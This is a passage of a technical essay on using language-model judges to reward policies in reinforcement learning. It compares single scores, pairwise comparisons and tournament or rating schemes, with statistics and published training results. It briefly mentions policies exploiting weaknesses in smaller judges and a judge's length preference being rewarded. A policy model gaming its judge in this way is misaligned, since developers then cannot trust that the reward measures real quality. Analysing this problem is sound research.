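During reinforcement learning, this judge compared each response with a reference answer, and the response earned a reward only if it won. This requires one comparison per response, so a group takes no more calls than with the pointwise judge. But the reward is coarse. If six of the eight responses win, all six get the same advantage of +0.58 and the two losers get −1.73. If all eight win, the group provides no signal.

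The laboratory dealt with position bias while training the judge. If the judge rates response A 0.8 points above response B when A comes first, it should still rate A 0.8 points above B when B comes first. The laboratory penalized any discrepancy between the two margins in proportion to its square. To the extent that this works, the developer can judge each pair once and avoid the cost of judging it in both orders.

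| Benchmark | After supervised training | After pointwise stage | After pairwise stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard V2 (chat) | 60.2 | 66.6 | 73.8 |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 44.4 | 47.7 | 55.1 |
| LiveCodeBench V6 (coding) | 62.0 | 66.0 | 65.6 |

The gains on the two conversational benchmarks were larger in the pairwise stage, but the comparisons may not be the reason. The second judge was trained on different data, including conversations with several turns, and the policy it trained had already been trained in the first stage. A fair test would start both stages from the same model and train both judges on the same pairs.

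### Testing the explanation from cost

The table lists each developer's chosen format separately from its stated reason. The last column shows whether the developer trained policies with different formats to compare the results.

| System | Date | Format of the training reward | Stated reason | Formats compared in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | December 2025 | Pairwise, in a ring | Cost, for the ring; none for using pairs | No |
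| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | March 2026 | Pairwise, with principles | Control over behaviour, for the principles | No |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | June 2026 | Pairwise, with a larger judge | Resistance to reward hacking, for the larger judge | No |
| CharacterFlywheel (Nie and colleagues) | March 2026 | Pointwise | None | No, only the judges' accuracy |
| Nanbeige4.1-3B (Nanbeige LLM Lab) | 2026 | Pointwise, then pairwise against a reference | Quality, then limited data | No, only successive stages |

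Cost clearly influenced NVIDIA's choice of a ring, but it can't explain why the company used pairs, since single scores would have taken less GPU time. In the earlier example of short answers and verdicts of 1,000 tokens, a single score takes 11,000 units of GPU time and a comparison takes 11,800. With 16 calls per prompt either way, the ring uses about 7% more GPU time than single scoring, while a round robin uses eight times as much. If the judge writes twice as much when it discusses two responses, the ring uses about twice as much GPU time as single scoring. NVIDIA didn't explain what it expected to gain from the extra computation.

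NVIDIA did not save computation on the judge either. Nano's judge used 22 billion parameters per token, about seven times as many as the policy. A judge using 3 billion could have compared all 120 pairs with roughly the computation the larger judge needed for 16. In effect, NVIDIA chose fewer comparisons by a stronger judge over more by a weaker one, though it does not describe the decision that way. When Ultra's policy exposed weaknesses in smaller judges, NVIDIA used a larger one. *DeepSeek-R1* addressed the same danger by restricting preference-based rewards to the last part of training, again for reasons of quality.

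The other two developers' choices are weaker evidence that cost decided the format. Nanbeige LLM Lab moved from single scores towards comparisons, the opposite of what cost pressure would suggest, though it kept the number of calls low by using a reference answer. Meta chose the cheaper format and gave up a little accuracy, as we would expect if cost were the reason. But Meta didn't state its reason, and the convenience of reusable scores would explain the choice equally well.

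Even when developers give a reason, it is weak evidence of why they chose a format. NVIDIA may have tried more comparisons, found no benefit and mentioned only their cost. Nanbeige LLM Lab may have ruled out a round robin as too expensive and not thought that worth mentioning.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish comparable descriptions of the judges that train their leading models. Their choices would better test whether cost decides the format, because a laboratory with a much larger budget could afford more comparisons if it expected them to help. If such a laboratory still scored responses one at a time, cost would be a poor explanation for its choice. If it compared every pair, it would seem more likely that NVIDIA settled for its ring because of a smaller budget.

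## When is comparing two responses more informative than scoring each?

Comparing two responses gives more information than scoring each when the comparison measures the difference between them with sufficiently less noise than separate scores do. How much less noise is needed depends on which pairs the judge compares and how often it has to read each response. Statisticians worked out much of this theory for human judges, before language models were used as judges.

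### Why scores do not contain the comparisons

A comparison made only by putting two scores in order cannot be more informative than the scores themselves. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that transforming data cannot add information about what the data measure. For example, if a judge gives two explanations of why bread rises a 9 and a 4, the scores show which one it prefers and by how much, but a comparison made from them keeps only the preference.

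The theorem is sound, but it applies only if people compare two items by scoring each in their heads and choosing the one with the higher score. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that premise on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers, randomly assigned to give numbers or to compare. In one task, some workers estimated the ages of people in photographs and others chose the older of two. They then converted the numbers into comparisons by ordering the answers to consecutive questions, counting a tie as half an error.

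These are the results in the later version of the work, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*:

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
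| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with one another. Direct comparisons had lower error in six of the seven tasks. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) later tested the data from six of the tasks. If comparisons were just scores put in order, the 2,017 direct comparisons and the 1,671 derived from scores should have followed the same distribution. The test rejected the hypothesis that they did (p = 0.003).

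Some of the differences are small, and the 2014 version's results were more favourable to comparing on every task except age, where they were the same. In 2014, the error from scoring distances was 46% rather than 20%, and comparing taglines was slightly better than scoring them rather than slightly worse. The times are not directly comparable either, because workers who compared saw the same items in pairs and so gave half as many answers. Judging ten ages took about six seconds per comparison and seven per score.

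### The same test with language models

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, had two Gemini models judge descriptions of simulated moon landings and checked their verdicts against the simulator's reward. When the models compared two descriptions directly, they were right 65.2% and 66.0% of the time. When they scored each description from 0 to 10, the order of the scores was right 57.1% and 55.3% of the time, with ties counted as half right.

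Ties account for much of that gap, because about half the pairs received equal scores. On the pairs with different scores, the figures imply accuracies of about 63% and 61%, although those pairs were probably easier than the rest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes the same problem with GPT-5, which could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. In a test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which response was better revealed differences that the coarse scores had hidden.

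So the premise also fails for language model judges, partly for a different reason than for human scorers, whose numbers are noisy. A language model may round two responses to the same score even when it can detect a difference by comparing them.

### How much less noise is enough?

A comparison provides at most one bit of information and a score can provide more, so comparisons are not always the better choice even when their error rate is lower. Shah and colleagues therefore asked when the lower noise of comparisons makes up for the lost information. In their model, every item has a hidden quality. A score equals that quality plus a random error with variance t. A comparison adds a random error with variance s to the difference between two items' qualities, and the judge reports only which item comes out ahead.

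Suppose a developer collects m judgments for n items and spreads them evenly. With scores, the average squared error per item is nt/m. With comparisons, it lies between two multiples of ns/m. These multiples depend on how far apart the qualities are relative to the noise, but not on n or m. The better format therefore depends only on the two noise levels and the range of qualities. It is the same for 16 items as for 1,000, and collecting more judgments does not change it.

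However, the theory does not establish where the threshold lies. With the constants in the 2014 version, comparisons are certain to be better only if s is less than 1/80 of t, and scores only if s is more than 5,000 times t. Even these limits assume the most favourable case. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring both kinds of noise on a few items with known answers before choosing a format.

For three of the tasks, they also repeatedly drew five workers from each group and combined their answers to estimate the items' true values. Comparisons gave a smaller squared error than scores for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and for distances (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, the two formats were almost equal, at 0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for scores.

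Comparisons recovered the order of the items better than scores did on all three tasks, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an unrelated one. Even for spelling, tau was 0.277 with comparisons and 0.129 with scores. A format can therefore rank responses better without measuring the gaps between them better. The distance task is weaker evidence, because the scores' tau of 0.085 fits the 46% error in the 2014 table much better than the 20% error in the later one.

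### Which pairs to compare

The bounds also depend on which pairs the judge compares. For n items and a fixed number of comparisons m, Shah and colleagues prove that the total squared error grows as n²/m if the judge compares every pair, or compares one central item with all the others. If the judge compares each item only with its neighbors in a chain or a ring, the error can grow at least as fast as n³/m. They tested five patterns of comparison on three of the Mechanical Turk tasks, with 140 workers per task. Comparing all pairs generally gave the most accurate estimates, and a chain gave the least accurate.

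The effect is easy to calculate for a group of 16 responses. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the judge report the size of each difference, with an error of variance s, instead of only a winner. Least squares then finds the 16 qualities that best fit all the reported differences. Two rules give the precision of the result:

- If the judge has compared A with B and B with C, adding the two differences gives an estimate of A minus C with variance 2s.
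- If two separate routes lead from A to C, with variances v₁ and v₂, least squares gives more weight to the more precise one. The combined variance is 1 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂).

Electrical resistors in series and in parallel follow the same two rules. The variance of an estimated difference is therefore s times the effective resistance between the two responses, in a circuit with a one-ohm resistor for each comparison. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) gives the general formula:

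effective resistance between a and b = (e_a − e_b)ᵀ L⁺ (e_a − e_b)

Here e_a is a list of zeros with a 1 in position a. The matrix L has each response's number of comparisons on its diagonal and −1 for every compared pair, and L⁺ is its pseudoinverse. Resistance also matters when the judge only names a winner. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) proves that the square root of the resistance governs how fast the error falls as the judge repeats each comparison.

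In a ring of 16 responses, two responses that are k steps apart in one direction are 16 − k steps apart in the other. The two routes have resistances k and 16 − k, which combine to k(16 − k)/16. The variance is 0.94s for neighbours and 4s for responses on opposite sides, and the average over all pairs is 2.83s.

With **one anchor**, the judge compares a single response, the anchor, with each of the other 15. The variance is s for the 15 pairs that include the anchor and 2s for the other 105, so the average is 1.875s.

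In a round robin of 16 responses, any two have one direct comparison, with variance s, and 14 routes through a third response, each with variance 2s. By symmetry, comparisons among the other 14 responses add nothing to the estimate of this difference. The precisions add up to 1/s + 14/(2s) = 8/s, so the variance is 0.125s.

If each response is scored once, with independent errors of variance t, the estimated difference between two responses has variance 2t. With paired comparisons, each with independent errors of variance s, the variance also depends on which pairs are compared. In a group of 64 responses, comparing one anchor response with each of the others takes 63 comparisons and gives an average variance of 1.97s across all pairs. Comparing each response with the next in a ring takes 64 comparisons and gives an average of 10.8s. The anchor's advantage grows in larger groups.

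Designs between these extremes can also be good. One is to number the responses from 0 to 15 in binary and compare each with the four whose numbers differ from its own in exactly one digit. This takes 32 comparisons and gives an average variance of 0.57s. Going round the ring twice also takes 32 comparisons but gives an average variance of 1.42s.

### Equal amounts of reading

Counting only the judgments flatters comparisons, because in a round robin the judge reads every response 15 times. It could instead score every response 15 times and average the scores, which would reduce the variance of a difference from 2t to 2t/15, or 0.133t. The round robin's 0.125s is lower only if s is below about 1.07t. The same calculation for the other designs gives:

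| Design | Comparisons | Responses read | Average variance | Repeated scoring, same reading | Comparing wins if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 16 | 32 | 2.83s | 1.00t | s < 0.35t |
| One anchor | 15 | 30 | 1.875s | 1.07t | s < 0.57t |
| Four opponents each | 32 | 64 | 0.57s | 0.50t | s < 0.87t |
| Round robin | 120 | 240 | 0.125s | 0.13t | s < 1.07t |

The anchor's row assumes that 30 scores could be spread evenly over 16 responses.

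If a judge compared two responses by scoring each independently and subtracting, the comparison's noise variance s would be 2t, twice that of a single score. Comparison would then be less informative than repeated scoring in every row. Even in a round robin, a direct comparison is more informative only if its noise variance is at most about 53% of 2t.

The Mechanical Turk results allow a rough check of whether people meet that standard. If errors are normally distributed and all pairs in a task are about equally hard, the error rates imply that direct comparisons had 38% of the noise variance of subtracted scores for circles, 43% for piano notes, and between 64% and 78% for the other three tasks with correct answers. By this estimate, a round robin would have beaten repeated scoring on two of the five tasks, even though comparing had the lower error rate on all five.

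The standard is less strict when writing verdicts takes much longer than reading responses. With an equal number of calls, the judge could score each response only 7.5 times, and the round robin would be more informative if s were below 2.13t. Even a judge that compared responses by subtracting one score from the other would meet this limit. The stricter limit is more accurate for long agent transcripts, where reading takes most of the judge's time.

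### Where the example is too simple

A judge that only names a winner provides less information than assumed in the example. For two responses of equal quality, with normally distributed errors, one verdict gives as much information as a measured difference with variance 1.57s. When the true gap is twice the standard deviation of the noise, the equivalent variance rises to 7.6s, because the better response nearly always wins and another win adds little information about the size of its lead. Even among closely matched responses, comparing every pair this way would need s below about 0.68t to beat repeated scoring for the same amount of reading.

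A forced choice can also make a negligible difference look decisive. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave the two responses to a question average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, respectively. They still picked winners when asked to compare the responses, but on many questions with almost no gap in scores, the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated.

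Such errors may do little harm to a policy. Yu proves that when errors are concentrated on nearly equal outcomes, better outcomes still earn more credit in the expected update, and clear differences keep almost their full weight. Position bias does not change the expected update if the order of presentation is random. If every comparison is equally likely to be misjudged, the whole signal weakens, and an error rate of 25% halves it.

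Yu checked this by training a policy to land the simulated spacecraft, first with correct comparisons and then with about 25% of them wrong. The final score was 262 with correct comparisons, 258 with errors near ties and 250 with position bias, but only 70 with errors spread evenly. A variant with a learned baseline scored 259 even with evenly spread errors. The feedback came from the simulator, with errors added artificially, so the test shows which kinds of error matter but not which kinds a language model makes.

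The example also assumes that errors are independent, so repetition averages them out. Suppose instead that half of the variance t comes from a fixed error for each response, perhaps because the judge overrates its confident tone. Averaging fifteen scores per response then reduces the variance of a difference only to 1.07t, not 0.133t, because the fixed errors contribute t however many scores are averaged. A round robin has the same problem if the judge overrates that response in every comparison. Comparing helps here only if seeing a second response makes the judge less likely to make the mistake.

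The example does not apply to pairwise judges that score both responses on a shared scale, as in NVIDIA's ring. If the errors in each response's two scores are independent with variance t, the difference between any two average scores has variance t, the same as repeated scoring with the same amount of reading. The ring is more accurate than repeated scoring if seeing the second response makes each score more accurate, and less accurate if the second response distorts the score.

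### Learning from differences between scores

A separate question is whether a reward model should learn from scores or from the differences between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two training methods for data in which every response already has a numerical reward. One trains the model to predict each reward, and the other trains it to predict the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

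The difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt is computed from those rewards, so by the data-processing inequality it contains no additional information. Training on differences can still lead to a better model, because subtraction removes any shift shared by all responses to a prompt. A model that predicts the rewards themselves has to account for these shifts, and if it is too simple to do so, trying to fit them distorts its estimates of the gaps between responses. When the learner chooses among a finite set of candidate models, Lee and colleagues prove an error bound for differences that has no term for this distortion.

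For linear models, neither predicting rewards nor predicting their differences is always better. Subtraction discards useful information when the rewards have no such shifts. In a simulation without shifts, predicting the rewards themselves worked better when few prompts had responses that differed in the feature that mattered. When the researchers added large enough shifts, predicting differences worked better.

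They then trained linear models to choose among responses from a small Llama model, using rewards from three existing reward models. They measured regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best response. With at least 64 labelled responses per prompt, training on differences gave lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, regret was lower by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

This experiment is evidence for training on differences but not for pairwise judging, because no judge compared two responses. Training on differences also doesn't require quadratic computation, since subtracting the average prediction error for each prompt gives exactly the same training loss as going through every pair.

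### Choosing pairs for the policy's benefit

The resistance calculation treats all pairs of responses as equally important, but a developer cares most about differences that affect the final policy. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a criterion for this. They study Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. For a given number of labels, they prove upper and lower bounds on how far the policy falls short of the best one, and both depend on the same quantity:

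trace(I × Σ⁺)

The matrix I describes how strongly each direction of change in the policy's parameters affects its behaviour, and Σ describes how much information the chosen pairs give about each direction. The quantity is large when the comparisons give little information about a direction that strongly affects behaviour. In the simplest case, where every response to a prompt has its own parameter, the quantity is proportional to a sum of effective resistances between pairs of responses, each weighted by the product of the two responses' probabilities under the best policy.

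In simulations, comparing mainly the responses that the initial policy writes most often did poorly and improved little with more labels, while pairs chosen by the criterion did better than random ones. The criterion also helped in two tests with language models. In one, Han and colleagues used it to select 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs in a dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. At both sizes, GPT-4.1 judged the policy's answers better than the dataset's preferred answers more often when the policy was trained on these pairs than when it was trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size.

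The method assumes that labels cost much more than responses, as they do with human annotators, so a developer can generate many responses and label only the most informative pairs. In online training with a model as judge, generation often takes longer than judging, so generating extra responses to avoid a few judgments could take more time than it saves. The criterion would still apply when choosing among the 120 possible pairs in an existing group.

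### Sorting with unreliable comparisons

If only the order of the responses matters, the judge can often skip comparisons whose results follow from earlier ones. With perfect verdicts, sorting a long list takes about n log₂ n comparisons, which is 64 for 16 responses and 384 for 64. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the factor by which this number grows when each verdict is wrong with a fixed probability p:

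factor = 1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))

I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

I(p) is the information in one unreliable verdict, in bits. The factor is 2.3 if 10% of verdicts are wrong and 6.6 if 25% are. For 64 responses, this gives about 875 comparisons at the 10% error rate and 2,520 at 25%, while a round robin takes 2,016. For 16 responses, it gives about 146 and 420, both more than the 120 in a round robin.

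These figures are only a rough guide for small groups, because the formula becomes exact only as lists grow long. It also gives the number of comparisons needed to find the entire order correctly with near certainty. A single round robin does not guarantee that accuracy, and GRPO does not require it.

Gu and Xu assume that each repeat of a comparison has an independent chance of being correct, but a language model may repeat its mistake. *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (2007) covers that case and proves that a number of comparisons proportional to n log n is still enough to find the order of n items that best fits the verdicts. With high probability, every item in that order is within a constant multiple of log n places of its true position, and the total displacement across all items is at most a constant multiple of n.

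Both results assume that a verdict is more likely to be right than wrong by some fixed margin, however similar the two items are. Yu's judges did not meet this condition, since they were close to chance when outcomes were nearly equal. The savings also depend on choosing each comparison based on earlier results, as some tournaments do. The judge must then make its comparisons in successive rounds, whereas it can run all of a round robin's comparisons at once if it has enough GPUs.

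## How can a few comparisons give every response a reward?

Sports tournaments can rank players without having everyone play everyone, and developers have borrowed their designs for online training. A round robin of eight responses takes 28 comparisons, while the five other designs compared below take between seven and 15. Each design produces a ranking, which a formula turns into rewards. However, some of these five designs can rank one of the best responses so low that GRPO makes it less probable.

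### Five shortcuts and their errors

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, compared a round robin with four cheaper designs for training agents that plan trips. Their judge reads two responses together and scores both, then does the same in the reverse order and adds up the scores. Whatever the design, the response in first place gets a reward of 1, the last gets 0, and the others are evenly spaced:

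reward = 1 − (place − 1) / (n − 1)

For eight responses, the advantages from best to worst are then +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22 in the top half of the ranking, and -0.22, -0.65, -1.09 and -1.53 in the bottom half. To show what can go wrong, we label the responses A to H in the same order.

The simplest shortcut is to compare seven of the responses with the eighth, called the anchor. In ArenaRL, the anchor is the response that the policy writes when it always picks the most probable next token, and the other seven are random samples. ArenaRL ranks the responses by the judge's scores, averaging the anchor's score over its seven comparisons. The other seven responses are never compared with each other, so an estimate of the difference between any two of them has twice the variance of a direct comparison. If the judge only named winners, the comparisons would show only which responses were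 better or worse than the anchor.

A knockout also takes seven comparisons, because each one eliminates a response. It starts with random pairs, and the winners advance until one is left. With correct verdicts, it always finds the best response, but the other places depend on the draw. Suppose the first pairs are A–B, C–D, E–F and G–H. A, C, E and G advance, A and E reach the final, and A wins. E comes second although it is only the fifth best. B, the second best, is eliminated in the first round and can finish no higher than fifth. B's advantage is therefore at most −0.22 instead of +1.09, so GRPO makes it less probable. In a random draw of eight, the two best responses meet in the first round one time in seven, and before the final three times in seven.

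A seeded knockout reduces the role of luck. It first compares every response with an anchor to get a provisional ranking, then pairs the highest seed with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, so the top two seeds can meet only in the final. This takes 14 comparisons, seven for each stage. Responses eliminated in the same round are ordered by the scores collected along the way. A single wrong verdict can still eliminate A in the first round, whereas in a round robin A would still win six of its seven matches. If every verdict had a 20% chance of being wrong, A would win all three of its knockout matches only 51% of the time.

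Double elimination removes a response only after its second loss. With eight responses, seven must lose twice, which takes 14 comparisons, or 15 if the eventual winner also loses once. If the judge is always correct, the best two responses, A and B, finish first and second regardless of the draw, because B can lose only to A. The lower places still depend on the draw.

In a Swiss tournament, no response is eliminated. Each round pairs responses that have the same number of wins so far. Eight responses play three rounds of four comparisons, or 12 in total. Zhang and colleagues give the number of comparisons as N log N, which would be 24, but the procedure they describe takes half that. After three rounds, one response has three wins, three have two, three have one and one has none. The tie-break adds up the wins of each response's opponents, so the middle places depend partly on which opponents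 a response faced.

| Design | Comparisons, n = 8 | Comparisons, n = 16 | Successive rounds, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 7 | 15 | 1 |
| Knockout | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Swiss | 12 | 32 | 3 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 30 | 4 |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 30 or 31 | 6 or 7 |
| Round robin | 28 | 120 | 1 |

The last column matters for delay. If a judge takes 9.5 seconds per verdict, six successive rounds take 57 seconds however many GPUs are available, while a round robin can finish in 9.5 seconds with enough GPUs.

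### Elo ratings and the order of matches

Ratings are another way to turn match results into rewards. The Elo system, best known from chess, changes both players' ratings after every match:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings before the match, K is the step size, and the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) rates competing AI agents using a starting rating of 1200 and a K of 32.

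Suppose A beats B when both are rated 1200. A's expected score was 0.5, so A rises by 16 points to 1216 and B falls to 1184. Next B beats C, which is still rated 1200. B's expected score was only 0.477, so it gains 16.7 points. Finally C beats A, which completes a cycle. Each response has now won once and lost once, so the results don't favour any of them. But the ratings are 1198.50 for A, 1200.74 for B and 1200.77 for C. A comes last because it won when the ratings were equal and lost when it had the highest rating.

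These differences are small, but GRPO divides them by their standard deviation. The advantages become −1.41 for A, +0.69 for B and +0.72 for C, so the policy learns to avoid A only because of the order of the matches. If B's win over C had come first and A's win over B last, B would have ranked lowest. With the original order but a step size of K = 320, B would rank ahead of C.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model directly avoids both problems. According to *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (2022), Elo updates are steps of stochastic gradient descent on this model. Each step adjusts two ratings to make the latest result more probable. A direct fit finds the ratings that make all the results together most probable, so the order doesn't matter and there is no K to choose. *The Token Games* (2026), which rates language models by their puzzle duels, fits all the results at once on the Elo scale,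 where a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. For the cycle above, the fit gives all three responses the same rating and therefore no advantage.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a judge that reasons before choosing between two responses, and uses Elo ratings from its choices as rewards for GRPO. The judge compares each of the eight responses in a group with four randomly chosen others, making 32 comparisons in total, four more than it would take to compare every pair once. Some pairs are compared twice, so the 32 comparisons cover only about 23 of the 28 pairs on average. Repeated comparisons can average out some noise, but choosing four others per response takes fewer comparisons than judging every pair only in groups of ten or more.

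The same paper uses a knockout for a task that suits it better, choosing the best of several answers. With a 32-billion-parameter judge and eight answers to each mathematics problem, the knockout chose a correct answer 90.0% of the time and the Elo system 90.3%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 88.2% and 88.5%. Eliminating the second-best answer early does no harm when only the winner counts, but GRPO uses every place in the ranking.

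### When responses face different opponents

When every response has been compared with every other, a Bradley–Terry fit puts them in the same order as their number of wins. The fit becomes useful when responses have faced different opponents. Two responses may each have won half their comparisons, one against the strongest responses in the group and the other against the weakest. Their win rates are equal, but the fit gives the first a higher score.

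Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Arena*, use the fit for this reason. They train a policy on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and use a judge only when the responses to a problem are all right or all wrong, because the check then gives no signal. As soon as a response finishes, the judge compares it with the best, the median and the worst of those already finished. Early responses have fewer opponents, so a group of eight takes 18 comparisons and a group of 16 takes 42, compared with 120 for a round robin of 16. Only three comparisons in the group of 16 have to wait for the last response, instead of 15.

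An unbeaten response would get an infinite rating in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, because a higher rating always makes its wins more probable. Zhou and colleagues keep the ratings finite by penalizing large ones, then rescale them to run from 0 to 1. They report that this design performed competitively with a full round robin. The whole method beat training on checkable rewards alone by 7.6% on average, but much of that gain may come simply from learning from groups that would otherwise have gone unused.

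### What to do with a cycle

Methods that put responses on a single scale can't represent cycles. Multidimensional versions of Elo can, but GRPO still needs one number per response. Win counts treat the three responses in a cycle as equal, while Elo scores some of them higher because of the order of matches. Kemeny aggregation chooses the ranking that agrees with the most verdicts.

If the judge compares each pair once and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Kemeny aggregation can't choose between the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, because each contradicts exactly one verdict. Repeated votes can break the tie. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair and prefers A to B by 7 to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. The ranking A-B-C agrees with 7 + 6 + 3 = 16 of the 24 votes, C-A-B with 14 and B-C-A with 12. Kemeny aggregation therefore chooses A-B-C, which overrules only the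 closest vote, the one between C and A.

Wang and colleagues use an approximation of this method in RRC, which compares all pairs and rewards responses for their wins. The approximation accepts the most lopsided verdict first, then the next, and skips any that would create a cycle. Without this repair, scores on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, fell by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 with an 8-billion-parameter judge. The repair therefore seems to help, though it can turn a close vote into a large update. In the example, win counts would give all three responses an advantage of zero, whereas the repaired ranking gives them +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

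### What evenly spaced rewards discard

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the responses are in quality. Suppose one response deserves a 9 and the other seven deserve a 3. With these scores as rewards, the best response has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. With evenly spaced rewards, the best response gets only +1.53, and the seven equal responses range from +1.09 to −1.53. If the order of those seven is random, the errors average out over many prompts. But if the judge slightly prefers longer answers, it ranks the longer ones higher every time, and the policy is strongly rewarded for writing more.

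Evenly spaced rewards give eight nearly identical responses the same eight advantages as eight very different ones. Scores have a related weakness, since GRPO also enlarges small gaps when it divides by the standard deviation, but responses with equal scores still get equal advantages. However, evenly spaced rewards limit the damage from a single absurd score, which could otherwise dominate the group.

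Win counts reflect the gaps in quality between responses only when the judge sometimes gets close pairs wrong. If the judge always prefers the better response, eight responses win 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 of their matches, however large or small the gaps. Wang and colleagues' argument that win counts preserve the gaps, because a much better response beats more opponents, is therefore only partly true. RRC's published algorithm discards whatever information about the gaps the counts do hold, because it first turns the wins into a strict ranking and then rewards each response for the number of responses below it.

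### Results on travel planning

To test the designs in training, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and groups of eight. The model had first learned from example trips. They then tested it on 250 requests in five categories, such as finding nearby places or planning a one-day trip. Two other models judged how often its plan beat a reference plan:

| Design | Comparisons per group | Mean win rate |
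|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout came within 0.4 points of the round robin with half the comparisons. It also beat double elimination, which used as many comparisons but started from a random draw. Zhang and colleagues did not train with an unseeded knockout, so it is unclear how much the seeding contributed to these results.

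The differences between the designs are less certain than the table suggests. With 250 requests, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about three points. Nearly all the variation also comes from one category, finding nearby places, where the seeded knockout reached 69.9%, the round robin 66.3% and the anchor only 41.3%. Averaged over the other four categories, the anchor did about as well with seven comparisons (24.4%) as the round robin did with 28 (24.5%), while the Swiss tournament reached 24.6% and the seeded knockout 23.2%.

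Using a larger group raised the win rate more than using a better tournament did. With a seeded knockout, the mean win rate was 20.8% for groups of two, 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of 16. The knockout for a group of 16 took 30 comparisons, only two more than a round robin of eight, although the policy had to write twice as many responses.

### Did the comparisons cause the gain?

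GRPO with a separate score for each response ended at 16.4%, exactly where it had started, while the seeded knockout reached 41.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the scores, but their two judges also worked from different material. The pointwise judge was given only the final answer, while the pairwise judge was given the whole trajectory, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. The models that judged the test were given trajectories too, so pairwise training rewarded qualities that the test measured but the pointwise judge had no access to.

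A follow-up by some of the same researchers helps to separate the two explanations. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, report results for two pairwise methods whose judge read only final answers. One, Pref-GRPO, compares every pair and uses win rates as rewards. The other, Writing-Zero, compares each response with one reference chosen at random from the group. Both used the same policy model, judge and supervised training as the pointwise run:

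| Method | What the judge read | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with single scores | Answers | 16.4% |
| Writing-Zero | Answers | 25.8% |
| Pref-GRPO | Answers | 32.2% |
| ArenaRL, seeded knockout | Whole trajectories | 41.8% |

The last figure comes from the earlier paper, but the two papers report the same results for GRPO and for the model before reinforcement learning. Comparing answers instead of scoring them therefore accounts for 15.8 of the 25.4 points. The other 9.6 could come from reading the trajectories, from the tournament or from chance.

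ArenaRL's results on writing tasks also suggest that training on comparisons helps. ArenaRL averaged 80.3 across three benchmarks, while GRPO averaged 73.6. The benchmarks scored each text separately, so they didn't favour a policy trained on comparisons.

The gain from comparing answers required much more judging. For eight groups of 16 responses, Pref-GRPO called the judge 960 times and used 3.87 million tokens, while pointwise scoring took 128 calls and 0.29 million tokens. Writing-Zero achieved about 60% of Pref-GRPO's gain with an eighth of the comparisons. The seeded knockout took 240 calls and 1.52 million tokens. Compared with Pref-GRPO, it reduced tokens less than calls because each comparison covered two whole trajectories.

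ArenaFlow tries to learn more from each comparison instead of adding more comparisons. It keeps the seeded knockout, but the judge also identifies the steps that decided each match. In responses with a positive advantage, these steps get extra credit, up to double the normal advantage, and steps that won matches in later rounds get more weight. The judge also describes useful strategies, which the system stores and adds to the policy's prompt on later tasks.

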